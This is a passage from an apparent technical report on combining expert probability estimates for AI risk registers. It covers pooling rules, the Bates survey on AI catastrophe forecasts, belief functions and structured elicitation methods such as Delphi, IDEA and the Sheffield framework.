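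Independence is harder to preserve when estimates are combined. Suppose two experts assess a filter for dangerous requests and a separate check on users' accounts, and both think that if one safeguard failed, the other would be no more likely to fail. One expert gives each safeguard a 10% chance of failing, and the other gives each 0.1%. The linear pool, which averages their estimates, gives each safeguard a 5.05% chance of failing and puts the chance that both fail at 0.5%, about twice the 0.26% that independence would imply. The pooled figures therefore treat the two failures as linked, although both experts think they are independent.

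The logarithmic pool keeps the two safeguards independent in this example. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022), a survey of pooling functions, confirms that it preserves independence between whole variables. But it can fail to do so for events that group several finer outcomes, and Elkin and Pettigrew conclude that neither pool protects every judgement of independence unless one expert has all the weight. Genest and Wagner (1987), in *Further evidence against independence preservation in expert judgement synthesis*, found the same problem in a large class of rules once there are at least five possible outcomes, and concluded that analysts should stop requiring rules to preserve independence. Their position seems sensible in the example, because the filter failing would be a reason to trust the pessimistic expert about the account check too.

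A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if pooling the estimates and then updating on shared evidence gives the same answer as updating each estimate and then pooling. Suppose the company sees a warning sign that would certainly appear before an attack and has a 1% chance of appearing otherwise. Each expert's odds of an attack then rise a hundredfold. The logarithmic pool rises to 3.8% in either order. The linear pool rises to 19.5% if the company pools first and 13.9% if the experts update first.

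Elkin and Pettigrew argue that if a company is liable for harm when its collective probability exceeded some threshold, a rule without external Bayesianity could make its liability depend on whether it combined the estimates before or after updating them on new evidence. Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014), in *Groupthink*, argue on different grounds that groups should update in the standard way. They take the argument that a person who updates differently will accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money, and extend it to groups.

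Extremising a logarithmic pool stops it from being externally Bayesian. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) explains that the pool is fully externally Bayesian when its weights add up to 1, but extremising by 1.5 makes them add up to 1.5. If the experts update before the analyst pools and extremises, the evidence multiplies the odds by 1,000 instead of 100. The result is 0.8%, compared with 0.08% if the update comes afterwards.

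### Why no rule has every property

The central theorem applies when experts give coherent probabilities for the same events, there are at least three possible outcomes, and the rule must work for any combination of opinions. As Elkin and Pettigrew explain, such a rule has to be a linear pool if it meets two conditions:

- The pooled probability of an event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event.
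- If all the experts agree on the probability of an event, the pool gives the same figure.

The reason is that if two events can't both happen, the pooled probability that one or the other happens must equal the sum of their pooled probabilities. Given the first condition, the rule must therefore give the same answer whether it adds the experts' figures before or after pooling. Weighted sums are the only functions that do this without ever producing a negative probability, and the second condition makes the weights add up to 1.

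Albert Madansky proved in 1964 that a linear pool is externally Bayesian for every set of opinions only if one expert has all the weight. A rule that meets the two conditions can therefore be externally Bayesian only if it makes one expert a dictator. Such a rule also can't guarantee that it preserves independence unless one expert has all the weight.

*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) explicitly states the requirement of at least three outcomes, which matters for a register. For a single yes-or-no event, the logarithmic pool meets both conditions and is also externally Bayesian. The median of five estimates is externally Bayesian too, because shared evidence doesn't change which expert is in the middle. The conflict appears when the company splits the hazard into several rows or connects it to other events, which it will probably need to do.

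Some statisticians think the theorem requires too much. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes the objection by Lindley and by Genest and Zidek that a pooled distribution is not any one person's belief, and so need not behave like one. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) argues against marginalisation in particular. In its example, a man asks two political scientists whether Richard Nixon's legal residence is in New Jersey or California, and whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. If one of them takes seriously the possibility that Nixon is an extraterrestrial, the man should ignore that person's view on the residence. A rule that uses only the answers about residence ignores this information.

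### Arithmetic or geometric means

Supporters of the linear and logarithmic pools disagree partly about which has been more accurate on past forecasts, which is a separate question from the pools' mathematical properties. They also disagree about what an extreme estimate means.

Supporters of geometric means object that averaging probabilities discards information. Suppose an outsider gives an event a 10% chance and a well-informed insider gives it 1 in 1,000. The arithmetic mean is about 5%, and it stays there if the insider says 1 in 10,000 instead. The logarithmic pool, a normalized geometric mean, falls from 1.04% to 0.33%. Critics reply that the example works only because it assumes the expert with the extreme estimate knows more, and that anyone who knew this should give the insider more weight under either rule.

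*Average probabilities, not log odds* considers what to believe when one expert says 10%, another says 1%, and there is no way to know which to trust. The arithmetic mean is 5.5% and the logarithmic pool is 3.2%. The post defends the arithmetic mean, which is the natural answer for someone who thinks one of the experts is right and each is equally likely to be.

In that situation the arithmetic mean follows from the laws of probability. Suppose a player wins a game only if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair. The other has either a 2% or a 98% chance of landing heads, with equal probability, so the chance of winning is either 1% or 49%. The overall chance is the mean of these, 25%, and a player who used the logarithmic pool's 9% would turn down good bets.

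The arithmetic mean also seems better suited to decisions with large stakes. One commenter in a debate among forecasters compared a guaranteed reward of 10 with a gamble that pays 500 if it succeeds. Two experts put the chance of success at 10% and 0.1%. The gamble's expected value is about 25 under the arithmetic mean and 5 under the logarithmic pool, so it beats the guaranteed reward only under the arithmetic mean. If the second expert's estimate fell to 1 in a billion, the expected value under the logarithmic pool would drop to 0.005, even though the first expert still gave the gamble a 10% chance.

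The same commenter found a case where neither mean works. Two experts put an institution's yearly chance of collapse at 10% and 0.1%, which imply expected lifetimes of 10 and 1,000 years. These average 505 years, which corresponds to a yearly chance of about 0.2%. The linear and logarithmic pools both give far higher chances. The right average depends on what the company will calculate from it.

External Bayesianity is the strongest theoretical argument for the logarithmic pool, but Elkin and Pettigrew doubt that it is always desirable. In their example, Daniel and Fang are equally expert in horse racing. Daniel thinks a horse called Sugar probably won yesterday, Fang thinks she probably lost, and they then learn that she won. Daniel was more accurate, so his opinion about today's race arguably deserves more weight, but external Bayesianity requires the weights to stay the same.

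The linear pool can account for such predictions. A theorem by Howard Raiffa shows that pooling gives the same result whether it is done before or after updating, if each expert's new weight is proportional to the old weight multiplied by the probability the expert gave to the evidence. In the warning-sign example, A expected the sign with a probability of 1.99% and E with 1.00%, so A should end up with about twice E's weight. With the new weights, the linear pool is 19.5% in either order.

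*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* connects each pooling method to a way of scoring forecasts. Suppose two experts say 10% and 50%, and an analyst wants the largest guaranteed improvement over picking one of them at random. The analyst should report the arithmetic mean, 30%, if the penalty is the square of the error, and the logarithmic pool, 25%, if the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happens. The squared penalty is almost the same for forecasts of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, while the logarithmic penalty is considerably larger for the lower forecast if the event occurs. A risk owner who cares about that difference has some reason to prefer the logarithmic pool.

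The choice of pooling method also depends on what information the experts share. Dietrich and List, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, argue that linear pooling can be justified as a fair procedure but not as a way to find the truth. They favour geometric pooling when the experts share the same information, and multiplying the opinions together when each has private information. In principle, an analyst could treat every estimate as evidence and model how reliable each expert is and how much their information overlaps, though for AI hazards the overlap is largely a guess. Baccelli and Stewart, in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, show that this ideal method gives the same result as geometric pooling only under restrictive conditions.

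### When to extremise

Private information is also the main reason to extremise. Suppose three players are each dealt one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the king wins. The first two players look at their own cards, and each says that the third has a 50% chance of winning. Each answer shows that the speaker doesn't hold the king, so the third player must have it. Together the two estimates justify certainty, even though their average is 50%.

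The usual formula has a problem with rare hazards, because it pushes estimates away from 50%. That makes sense if cautious experts have moved their answers too close to 50%, but few people would start from 50% when considering a $10 billion attack. A variant pushes the pooled figure away from a chosen baseline instead:

new log-odds = baseline + factor × (average log-odds − baseline)

If the baseline in the five-expert case is 1 in 100,000, a factor of 1.5 gives −5 + 1.5 × (−3.4 + 5) = −2.6, or a probability of about 0.0025. The ordinary formula with the same factor gave 0.000008. Extremising can therefore raise or lower the estimate, depending on the baseline, which nobody has measured.

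The size of the factor matters just as much. Researchers who tuned it on past geopolitical forecasts got their best results with values between about 1.2 and 3.9. In the five-expert case, the ordinary formula gives about 1 in 12,000 with a factor of 1.2 and less than 1 in 10 trillion with a factor of 3.9. Factors that worked for fairly ordinary political events are a poor guide to a hazard that all five experts consider rare.

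### Pooling before or after multiplying

Analysts often divide a scenario into steps, so they have to decide whether to pool experts' estimates before or after multiplying the steps' probabilities. Suppose an attacker must get past a model's safeguards and then carry out the attack successfully. One expert gives these steps probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001, and the other gives them 0.001 and 0.1. Each expert's figures multiply to 0.0001, so they agree about the overall risk.

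If the analyst averages each step first, both averages are 0.0505 and their product is about 0.0026, roughly 26 times either expert's answer. The arithmetic is correct, but the calculation combines the first expert's pessimism about the safeguards with the second's pessimism about the attack.

Raiffa's theorem explains the error. The second step matters only if the first happens, and the first expert considered the first step a hundred times more likely than the second expert did. If it happens, the first expert should therefore get about 99% of the weight when the estimates for the second step are combined. The pooled probability of the second step is then about 0.002. Multiplying this by 0.0505, the pooled probability of the first step, gives about 0.0001, which is the correct result.

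The logarithmic pool does better here, giving each step about 0.0104 and a product of 0.00011. The small error comes from using odds instead of probabilities, and it can become very large when some of the probabilities are high. A commenter on an essay about AI risk imagined two forecasters, Aida and Bjorn, estimating the chance of a catastrophe that requires six steps. Aida gives each step a 10% chance, for a total of 1 in a million. Bjorn gives each step 99%, for a total of 94%.

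| Rule | Pool the totals | Pool each step, then multiply |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 47% | 2.6% |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.4% | 21% |

Averaging the steps first makes the arithmetic result much lower this time and the logarithmic result about fifty times higher. Bjorn's 99% corresponds to odds of 99 to 1, which greatly raises the logarithmic pool for each step. But when the steps are multiplied into a total, a step at 99% has hardly any effect, while a few steps at 10% make the whole scenario very unlikely.

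Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized*, consider an approach that pools experts' probabilities for "basic" events first and then derives the probabilities of other events from them. This could suit a company that has good reason to treat its steps as basic and independent. It is riskier when experts disagree about the whole scenario, as Aida and Bjorn do.

### The "Dissolving AI Risk" dispute

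Bates's *Dissolving AI Risk*, the essay that prompted the example of Aida and Bjorn, shows how much these choices can matter with real answers. Bates surveyed 42 readers of online forums about AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as experts. The respondents estimated the probability of each of six steps leading to a catastrophe in which AI escapes human control, assuming that someone builds highly capable AI.

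Bates then created 5,000 synthetic forecasts. For each one, a computer picked a random respondent's answer to each step and multiplied the six answers together. The logarithmic pool of these forecasts was 1.6%, which became the essay's headline estimate. Bates had changed any answer of 0% to 1% and any answer of 100% to 99%, because the calculation used odds. As a result, an answer of 99.9% counted as more certain than one of 100%.

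The essay and the exchanges below it contain several other ways of combining the same survey answers:

| Calculation | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Logarithmic pool for each step, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Multiply each respondent's own steps, then take the arithmetic mean | 17.3% |
| Take the arithmetic mean for each step, then multiply | 9.7% |
| Multiply each respondent's own steps, then use the logarithmic pool | 2.3% |
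| Multiply randomly mixed steps, then use the logarithmic pool | 1.6% |

The highest result is almost twelve times the lowest. One objection was that random mixing treats a person's six answers as unrelated, when someone optimistic about one step may well be optimistic about the others. Bates found some correlation in the answers and accepted that mixing might have reduced the result by about half, but thought the main argument still held. The result also depended heavily on a few low answers. When Bates removed the highest and lowest 10% of estimates for each step, the headline figure rose to about 7%.

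A more damaging objection was that 1.6% cannot be the overall probability of catastrophe if the synthetic forecasts are possible worlds, as Bates treated them. Bates gave a 7.6% chance that the real world is one where the risk exceeds 35%, and those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the overall probability. On this interpretation, the overall probability must be the forecasts' arithmetic mean, about 9.7%.

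Some commenters still preferred the logarithmic pool for combining people's considered opinions, but wanted to apply it to each respondent's total, which would give 2.3%. Bates thought either average was defensible and considered the spread of the forecasts more important. About half of the forecasts put the risk below 3%, and around 5% put it at 50% or more. The essay recommended that funders pay for research into whether the world is a low-risk or a high-risk one, since a strategy for a middling risk might suit neither.

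## Recording a range instead of a number

An entry of "1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100" shows that the five experts' estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, which a pooled figure of 1 in 400 or 1 in 2,500 does not. The risk owner can also write it down without choosing a pooling rule. Theories that use intervals or sets in place of single probabilities are known as theories of imprecise probability. They differ on what the ends of a range mean, so a reader of the register needs to know which meaning the company intended.

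### Intervals, sets and boxes

The simplest form is an interval with a lower and an upper probability. The statistician Peter Walley, whose 1991 book helped establish the field, defined the two ends through bets. For a ticket that pays $1 million if the attack in the five-expert case happens, the lower probability gives the highest price at which a person would be sure to buy, and the upper probability gives the lowest price at which they would be sure to sell. Someone whose interval runs from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 would buy at up to $10 and sell at $10,000 or more. At prices in between they might refuse both, whereas someone with a single probability would always accept one side of the bet.

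A set of probability assignments contains more information than an interval, because each member of the set gives a probability for every event under discussion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members together represent the beliefs of one person or group. The interval for any single event runs from the lowest probability that any member assigns it to the highest.

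The difference between an interval and a set matters once a register has two related rows. In the earlier example, one expert put the chance of an attack at 1 in 100 for a power grid and 1 in 10,000 for a payment system, and the other reversed the figures. Separate intervals would put each attack at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, and adding their endpoints would give a total risk of between 0.02% and 2%. A set keeps each expert's figures together, which shows that they disagree about the likelier target but both put the total at 1.01%.

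Some ranges arise without any disagreement. Suppose everyone accepts that each of two safeguards has a 10% chance of failing, but nobody knows whether the same attack would defeat both. The chance that both fail could be anything from zero to 10%. Multiplying the two figures gives 1%, but this assumes that the failures are independent.

A probability box is useful when the size of the harm is uncertain too. It consists of two curves that give the lowest and highest probability that the loss will exceed each possible amount. For example, a register might put the chance of losing more than $1 billion between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20, and the chance of losing more than $100 billion between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 1,000. *Constructing probability boxes and Dempster-Shafer structures* reviews ways to build these boxes from data or theory, and calls them "mathematical kin" of the structures used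 in evidence theory.

The statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed evidence theory. The computer scientist Pearl (1990) explains in *Reasoning with Belief Functions* that the theory assigns probabilities to sets of possibilities as well as to individual ones. An analyst can therefore represent ignorance by giving some weight to "attack or no attack". Belief in an attack is the total weight of the evidence that implies one. The plausibility of an attack is one minus the belief that there will be no attack.

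| Form | Entry for the five-expert case |
|---|---|
| Interval | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 |
| Set of probabilities | All five estimates, each with the same expert's figures for related hazards |
| Probability box | Lowest and highest chances of exceeding several sizes of loss |
| Evidence theory | Belief, plausibility and the weight left to ignorance |

### Shared doubt and open disagreement

The interval from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 could describe two very different panels. On one, all five experts say the evidence is too thin for a narrower range, and each would accept any figure in the interval. The other is the panel from the five-expert case, where A and E give estimates at opposite ends of the interval and each thinks the other is wrong.

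If the company used 1 in 1,000 for its budget, nobody on the first panel would object. On the second, A would say the company had understated the risk tenfold, and E would say it had overstated it a hundredfold. If an attack then happened, investigators would want to know that the company had overruled a specific warning from A, which they could not learn from an entry with only the two endpoints. The panels also need different research. Almost any new evidence would help the first, but the second needs a test of whatever A and E disagree about.

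The width of a range is a poor measure of how much anyone knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two equally reliable witnesses, one reporting that a coin favours heads and the other that it favours tails. The range in this case is wide because the evidence conflicts, even though there may be a lot of it.

Walley and the philosopher Isaac Levi both made a related distinction about a single person's beliefs. Someone may have a definite probability in mind but be unable to state it exactly, or may have decided that the evidence doesn't justify a definite probability. Levi thought the second case was the interesting one. He wrote that refusing to settle on a definite probability may come from "a very clear and cool judgement" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*).

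A risk owner can find out which kind of panel the company has by asking each expert for a range. Suppose each of the five would accept any figure within one order of magnitude of their own estimate. A would go no lower than 1 in 1,000 and E no higher than 1 in 10,000, so no figure is acceptable to everyone. If each would accept figures within two orders of magnitude, all five ranges include 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The register could record that overlap as the range every expert accepts, next to the wider spread of their individual estimates.

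Levi's version of the theory blurs this distinction a little, because he wanted a set to include every weighted average of its members. If two experts give 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000, the set also includes 1 in 200, which neither expert believes. As with the linear pool, the averages can also contradict something the experts agree on, such as the independence of two safeguards.

### The die with three unseen faces

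In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) argues that discussions of AI catastrophe should use belief and plausibility alongside probability. Lohn starts with the example of a six-sided die. An observer has seen three faces, one with a star and two blank, and knows nothing about the other three.

Only one face certainly has a star, so the belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6. Two faces certainly have no star, so the other four could have one, and the plausibility is 4/6. Someone who had to give a probability might reasonably say 1/3, because one of the three visible faces has a star.

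Lohn writes this state of knowledge as three numbers that add up to one: certainty for the event (C), certainty against it (N) and ignorance (I). For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C, plausibility is C + I, and the brief calculates probability as

p = C / (C + N)

which gives 1/3 for the die.

Very different triplets can produce the same probability. One expert who gives catastrophe a 25% chance might hold [0.25, 0.75, 0], with no ignorance and a plausibility of 25%. Another who gives the same chance might hold [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], with hardly any evidence either way and a plausibility of 99.7%.

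Lohn applies this to the sceptics and the concerned group in the eight-week study by Rosenberg and colleagues, whose initial medians of 0.1% and 25% were 250 times apart. The two groups could nevertheless have had exactly the same belief:

| Group | Certainty for | Certainty against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 50.05% |
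| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% | 99.85% |

If these were their triplets, the groups would agree about the evidence for catastrophe but disagree about the evidence against it and about how much they don't know. Lohn presents this only as a mathematical possibility, since nobody asked the participants for triplets. He does expect that their beliefs differed, because the two groups started from different historical precedents.

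The example depends heavily on the formula for p, which leaves out ignorance and in effect assumes that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones. If an analyst instead divided the ignorance equally between the two outcomes, the die would have a 42% chance of showing a star, and the two groups' probabilities would be about 25% and 50%. The ratio between the groups' probabilities would fall from 250 to 2, although nobody's evidence had changed. A company that records triplets should therefore ask for the probability separately instead of calculating it from the triplet.

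Lohn recommends also asking how strong the evidence is that the event will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. These questions seem worth asking even if the company does no further arithmetic. E's estimate of 1 in 100,000 would deserve more confidence if it were based on tests in which skilled people failed to carry out the attack with the model's help than if it were based only on the fact that nobody has yet demonstrated a danger.

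### Dempster's rule and Yager's rule

Evidence theory is easiest to understand when the probabilities describe the reliability of a source. Shafer's *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* gives an example in which a witness, Betty, tells him that a tree has fallen on his car. Witnesses like her have been reliable 90% of the time, so his belief that a tree fell is 90%. His belief that no tree fell is 0%, because an unreliable witness may still be right. The plausibility that a tree fell is therefore 100%.

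Suppose a second, independent witness with the same reliability tells the same story. The chance that both are unreliable is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, so the belief rises to 99%. This is a simple use of Dempster's rule, which multiplies the weights from independent sources.

When sources contradict each other, some of the products of their weights support no possible outcome. Dempster's rule discards these products and scales up the remaining weights to sum to one, while Yager's rule counts them as ignorance.

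Lohn compares the rules with two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If they are also 85% and 80% certain that there will be no catastrophe, neither has any ignorance. The calculation is:

- Both support catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03
- Both support no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68
- They conflict: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29

Dempster's rule divides 0.03 by 0.71, the weight without conflict, which gives 4.2% for both belief and plausibility. Yager's rule leaves belief at 3% but raises plausibility to 0.03 + 0.29, or 32%. The brief repeats the calculation with other assumptions about the experts' remaining certainty:

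| Meaning of the remaining 85% and 80% | Dempster: belief, plausibility | Yager: belief, plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | 4.2%, 4.2% | 3%, 32% |
| Ignorance | 32%, 100% | 32%, 100% |
| Certainty against, but each expert is only 30% reliable | 7.8%, 58% | 7.6%, 59% |

The experts' headline figures are the same in every row, so an analyst who has only those figures could report any belief from 3% to 32%.

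The five-expert case gives even stranger results. If the experts assign no weight to ignorance, the weight on an attack is the product of their estimates, 10⁻¹⁷. The weight on no attack is the product of the last column in the original table, about 0.988, and the remaining 0.012 is conflict.

| Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster | About 10⁻¹⁷ | About 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Yager | About 10⁻¹⁷ | About 1.2% |

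A probability of 10⁻¹⁷ every three years means one attack in about 20 million times the age of the universe. E, the most sceptical expert, gives a figure a trillion times higher. If the experts assign no weight to ignorance, Dempster's rule works as if the company had started at 50% and then received five independent pieces of strong evidence of safety. But the experts probably know many of the same facts, such as that no attack like this has happened so far, and the rule counts those facts five times.

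Even if each expert had independent evidence, they would very likely not have started from 50%. If all five had started from 1 in 1,000, the correct combined probability would be about 1 in 100,000. If they had started from 1 in 10,000, it would be about 9%, because three of the five would then have found evidence that raised their estimates.

Yager's rule gives a more reasonable-looking plausibility of 1.2%, but this is higher than any of the five estimates and would keep growing as the company consulted more people. Five experts who all said 1 in 1,000 would produce a plausibility of 0.5%, and a hundred would produce 9.5%. This happens even though they agree completely, because the rule counts the small weight each gives to an attack as conflicting with the large weight the others give to safety.

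If an analyst applies Yager's rule to two experts, then combines the result with the third and so on, the order of the experts also affects the result. The plausibility is about 1% when A comes last and 0.001% when E does. To avoid this, the analyst must multiply all five experts' weights before moving any conflict to ignorance.

Both results also assume that the experts have no ignorance, which is unrealistic for an unprecedented attack. If the analyst treats each expert as 30% reliable, as in Lohn's third calculation, both rules give a belief of about 0.09% and a plausibility of about 17%. Belief rises by about 14 orders of magnitude. Nearly all of the 17% is the chance that all five experts are unreliable (0.7⁵), so the plausibility would be much the same for any other hazard they considered rare.

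Lohn acknowledges that the methods can give "strange and varied outcomes" and calls this an important shortcoming. For experts who have interpreted the same evidence differently, Lohn suggests a logarithmic pool of their triplets instead. In the five-expert case, this gives the earlier figure of 1 in 2,500 if there is no ignorance. Lohn adds that the order in which the experts are combined doesn't change the answer, but that is true only if the analyst adjusts the weights at each step.

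A company that entered 10⁻¹⁷ or 1.2% would have to name the rule it used to combine the estimates and state what it assumed about independence, ignorance and reliability. It would also need to list the original estimates, because nobody could work them out from the result.

### Pearl's objections to belief functions

Pearl argues that belief measures something people seldom ask about. In his interpretation, it is the probability that the evidence proves a claim, which can be much lower than the probability that the claim is true. An engineer with a broken circuit wants to know how likely it is that a component is faulty, not how likely it is that the evidence rules out every other explanation. In a risk register, a belief near zero means that the evidence is very unlikely to prove an attack is coming. Belief will be near zero for most unprecedented hazards, so an executive who mistakes it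 for the probability of the hazard could cancel a worthwhile mitigation.

Pearl's second objection concerns learning. Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and Peter will toss a coin to guess which, saying ham on heads and turkey on tails. If he is right, Paul wins $1,000. Paul's belief that he will win is zero, because neither result of the toss would guarantee it. If he learns that the sandwich is ham, his belief rises to 50%, since heads now guarantees a win. Learning that it is turkey would also raise his belief to 50%. Paul could therefore raise his belief just by imagining the answer, and Pearl concludes that belief is an unsafe basis for decisions. A developer that relied on it might pay for a test even though either result would change the register entry in the same way.

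Shafer replies that sets of probabilities violate the same principle, so the violation isn't a special defect of belief functions. He also thinks the principle is convincing only when a person knows in advance exactly what they might learn, which is rare outside games and planned experiments. He rejects the idea that belief must be a lower limit on some true probability. In his example, the 90% describes how often witnesses like Betty are reliable, not how often trees fall on cars.

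That reply defends the theory but makes it harder to use in a register, where the exposure formula and the acceptance criterion both need a probability. Pearl himself thinks belief functions are a rich language for describing evidence and fit the way people summarise what they have seen. Belief functions seem better suited to the notes that explain an estimate than to the likelihood field.

### Ranges that widen with new evidence

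New evidence can widen a range whatever the evidence turns out to be. Philosophers call this dilation. Suppose two experts both put the risk of an attack at 1 in 1,000, and the company is about to find out whether the number of suspicious requests to its model has fallen. Both think a fall is 50% likely if nobody is planning an attack. The first expert thinks attackers would hide their requests, so a fall is 90% likely if someone is planning an attack. The second thinks attackers would send more suspicious requests, so a fall is only 10% likely in that case.

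| Finding | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|
| Before the company looks | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Requests have fallen | 0.18% | 0.02% |
| Requests have not fallen | 0.02% | 0.18% |

The range was a single point, but it will widen to 0.02% to 0.18% whatever the company finds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Roger White's argument that this is a sign that something is wrong with imprecise probabilities. If people know they will soon hold the wider range whatever they learn, it seems they should hold it already.

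Defenders reply that each expert has updated correctly, and that the two possible outcomes differ even though they have the same endpoints. If requests fall, the first expert gives the higher estimate, and if they don't, the second does. A register has to record each expert's estimate to preserve that difference, which is lost if it records only "0.02% to 0.18%". Dilation is therefore a stronger objection to recording endpoints than to recording a set. It also shows that the experts' initial agreement was fragile, because it hid a dispute about how attackers behave.

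### Elga's two bets

The philosopher Elga (2010) argues in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* that a perfectly rational person would always have exact probabilities. He imagines two bets on whether it will rain, offered one after the other. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5, so it makes no sense to refuse both.

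Bet A is worth taking if the probability of rain is below 60%, and Bet B if it is above 40%. Someone whose range is 10% to 80% could refuse A because rain might be likely, then refuse B because it might be unlikely. Elga considers several rules that would prevent this and rejects them all. One is to always use the midpoint, 45%, but Elga sees little reason to object to exact probabilities if the range will produce exact prices anyway.

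Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend a rule that judges each option by its lowest expected value across the range. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, accepts that his argument fails against this rule. People who follow it and can foresee their later choices will take Bet A because they know they will then take Bet B. However, people who follow the rule will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information, which would be an awkward policy for a safety team. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also argue against Elga that people who use ranges of probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

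Supporters of ranges also cite Daniel Ellsberg's example of an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". The first choice implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the opposite, so no single set of exact probabilities explains both. If the probability of blue is instead a range from zero to two-thirds, a preference for known odds can explain both choices.

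Elga's bets illustrate a practical danger even if he is wrong about rationality. One department could reject a mitigation using the low end of a range, while another rejects a different mitigation using the high end of the same range. Each decision might look defensible alone, even if the company would certainly have been better off buying both. Auditors could not hold anyone responsible for the inconsistency unless the company had decided in advance how staff should use the range.

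### Ranges too wide to guide action

The range in the five-expert case includes the company's acceptance criterion of 1 in 2,000, so the company also needs a decision rule to tell whether the risk is acceptable. Some philosophers consider it a flaw in the theory that a range can leave a choice unsettled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people sometimes have no good reason to prefer one option to another, and that a theory should be able to represent this. But the company still has to either release the model or withhold it, and waiting means withholding it for now.

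A very wide range can also prevent learning. Suppose new evidence multiplies everyone's odds by ten. A range of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 becomes roughly 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 11, so the company learns that the risk is higher even though the experts are still almost as far apart. The same evidence would leave a range of 0–100% unchanged. Walley thought this was appropriate for complete ignorance, and pointed out that slightly narrower ranges do respond to evidence. A risk owner should therefore be wary of entering "unknown, 0–100%" if experts can say anything about the hazard.

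The encyclopedia mentions adding a best guess to the set as a compromise. A company could then sort the register's entries by best guess and use the range to show how far credible opinions extend. It would still have to explain where the best guess came from, so it would again have to choose between pooling rules.

Ranges are also harder to check against events. For single probabilities, a company can use a scoring rule that gives experts their best expected score when they report exactly what they believe. The encyclopedia reports a proof that no rule giving each forecast a single numerical score can do this for ranges in general, although researchers have proposed weaker substitutes. Without a good score, an expert who always answers "between 0 and 100%" would never be wrong, and the company would struggle to tell justified caution from a refusal to commit.

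## Structured elicitation and the tests of its accuracy

A company cannot wait to see which of its experts is right about an attack that may never happen, but it can plan how to question them and test them on questions whose answers it already knows. Researchers have designed such procedures since the 1950s and have checked several against real outcomes. Hardly any of those outcomes were as unlikely as the rarest hazards in an AI developer's register.

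### Delphi, IDEA and the Sheffield framework

Researchers at RAND, a US think tank, devised the Delphi method in the 1950s. A coordinator sends the experts an anonymous summary of their answers, often with the reasons behind the most extreme ones, and asks for revised estimates. This repeats until the answers change little from one round to the next. Because the experts never meet, a senior or forceful member has less influence over the rest.

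In the five-expert case, the summary would show a median of 1 in 1,000, and the coordinator would ask A and E why they are so far from it. They might then move towards the median simply because it is the median, which would make the panel look more certain although nobody had learned anything.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a version of Delphi that lets the experts talk to each other. As Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the experts first make estimates alone, then discuss them as a group, then update them individually. An analyst combines only the updated estimates. The experts do not have to agree, and the discussion is mainly for sharing evidence and finding out whether people have read a question differently.

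IDEA also has a four-part question, which is meant to reduce overconfidence:

- What is the lowest plausible value?
- What is the highest plausible value?
- What is your best guess?
- How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest values?

Experts choose different confidence levels, so the analyst stretches or shrinks their ranges to match a common level. Suppose an expert expects 20 attacks a year and is 60% confident that the number will be between 10 and 30. To get a 90% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60, which gives 5 to 35.

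This arithmetic fails for rare hazards. An expert might give a best guess of 1 in 1,000 and be 60% confident in a range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. Stretching that range to 90% confidence puts its lower end below zero. Stretching it on a logarithmic scale instead gives about 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 32. IDEA's designers usually drop the fourth part for the probability of a single event because it asks for a probability about a probability. Murray and colleagues keep it and avoid impossible values by fitting each expert's answers to a curve that covers only probabilities between 0 and 1.

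The statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield framework, which combines experts' judgments by agreement instead of calculation. The experts study a shared summary of the evidence and privately write down their judgments. A facilitator draws each expert's judgments as a probability curve, shows all the curves to the group and leads a discussion of the differences. The group then agrees on one curve to represent what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion.

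No member of the group has to hold that belief. In the five-expert case, A could accept a curve centred on 1 in 2,000 as a fair summary of the debate while still believing the risk is 1 in 100. The framework's forms also record the private judgments, so an auditor could find A's estimate later, but only if the company keeps the forms with the register.

### Cooke's scores and weights

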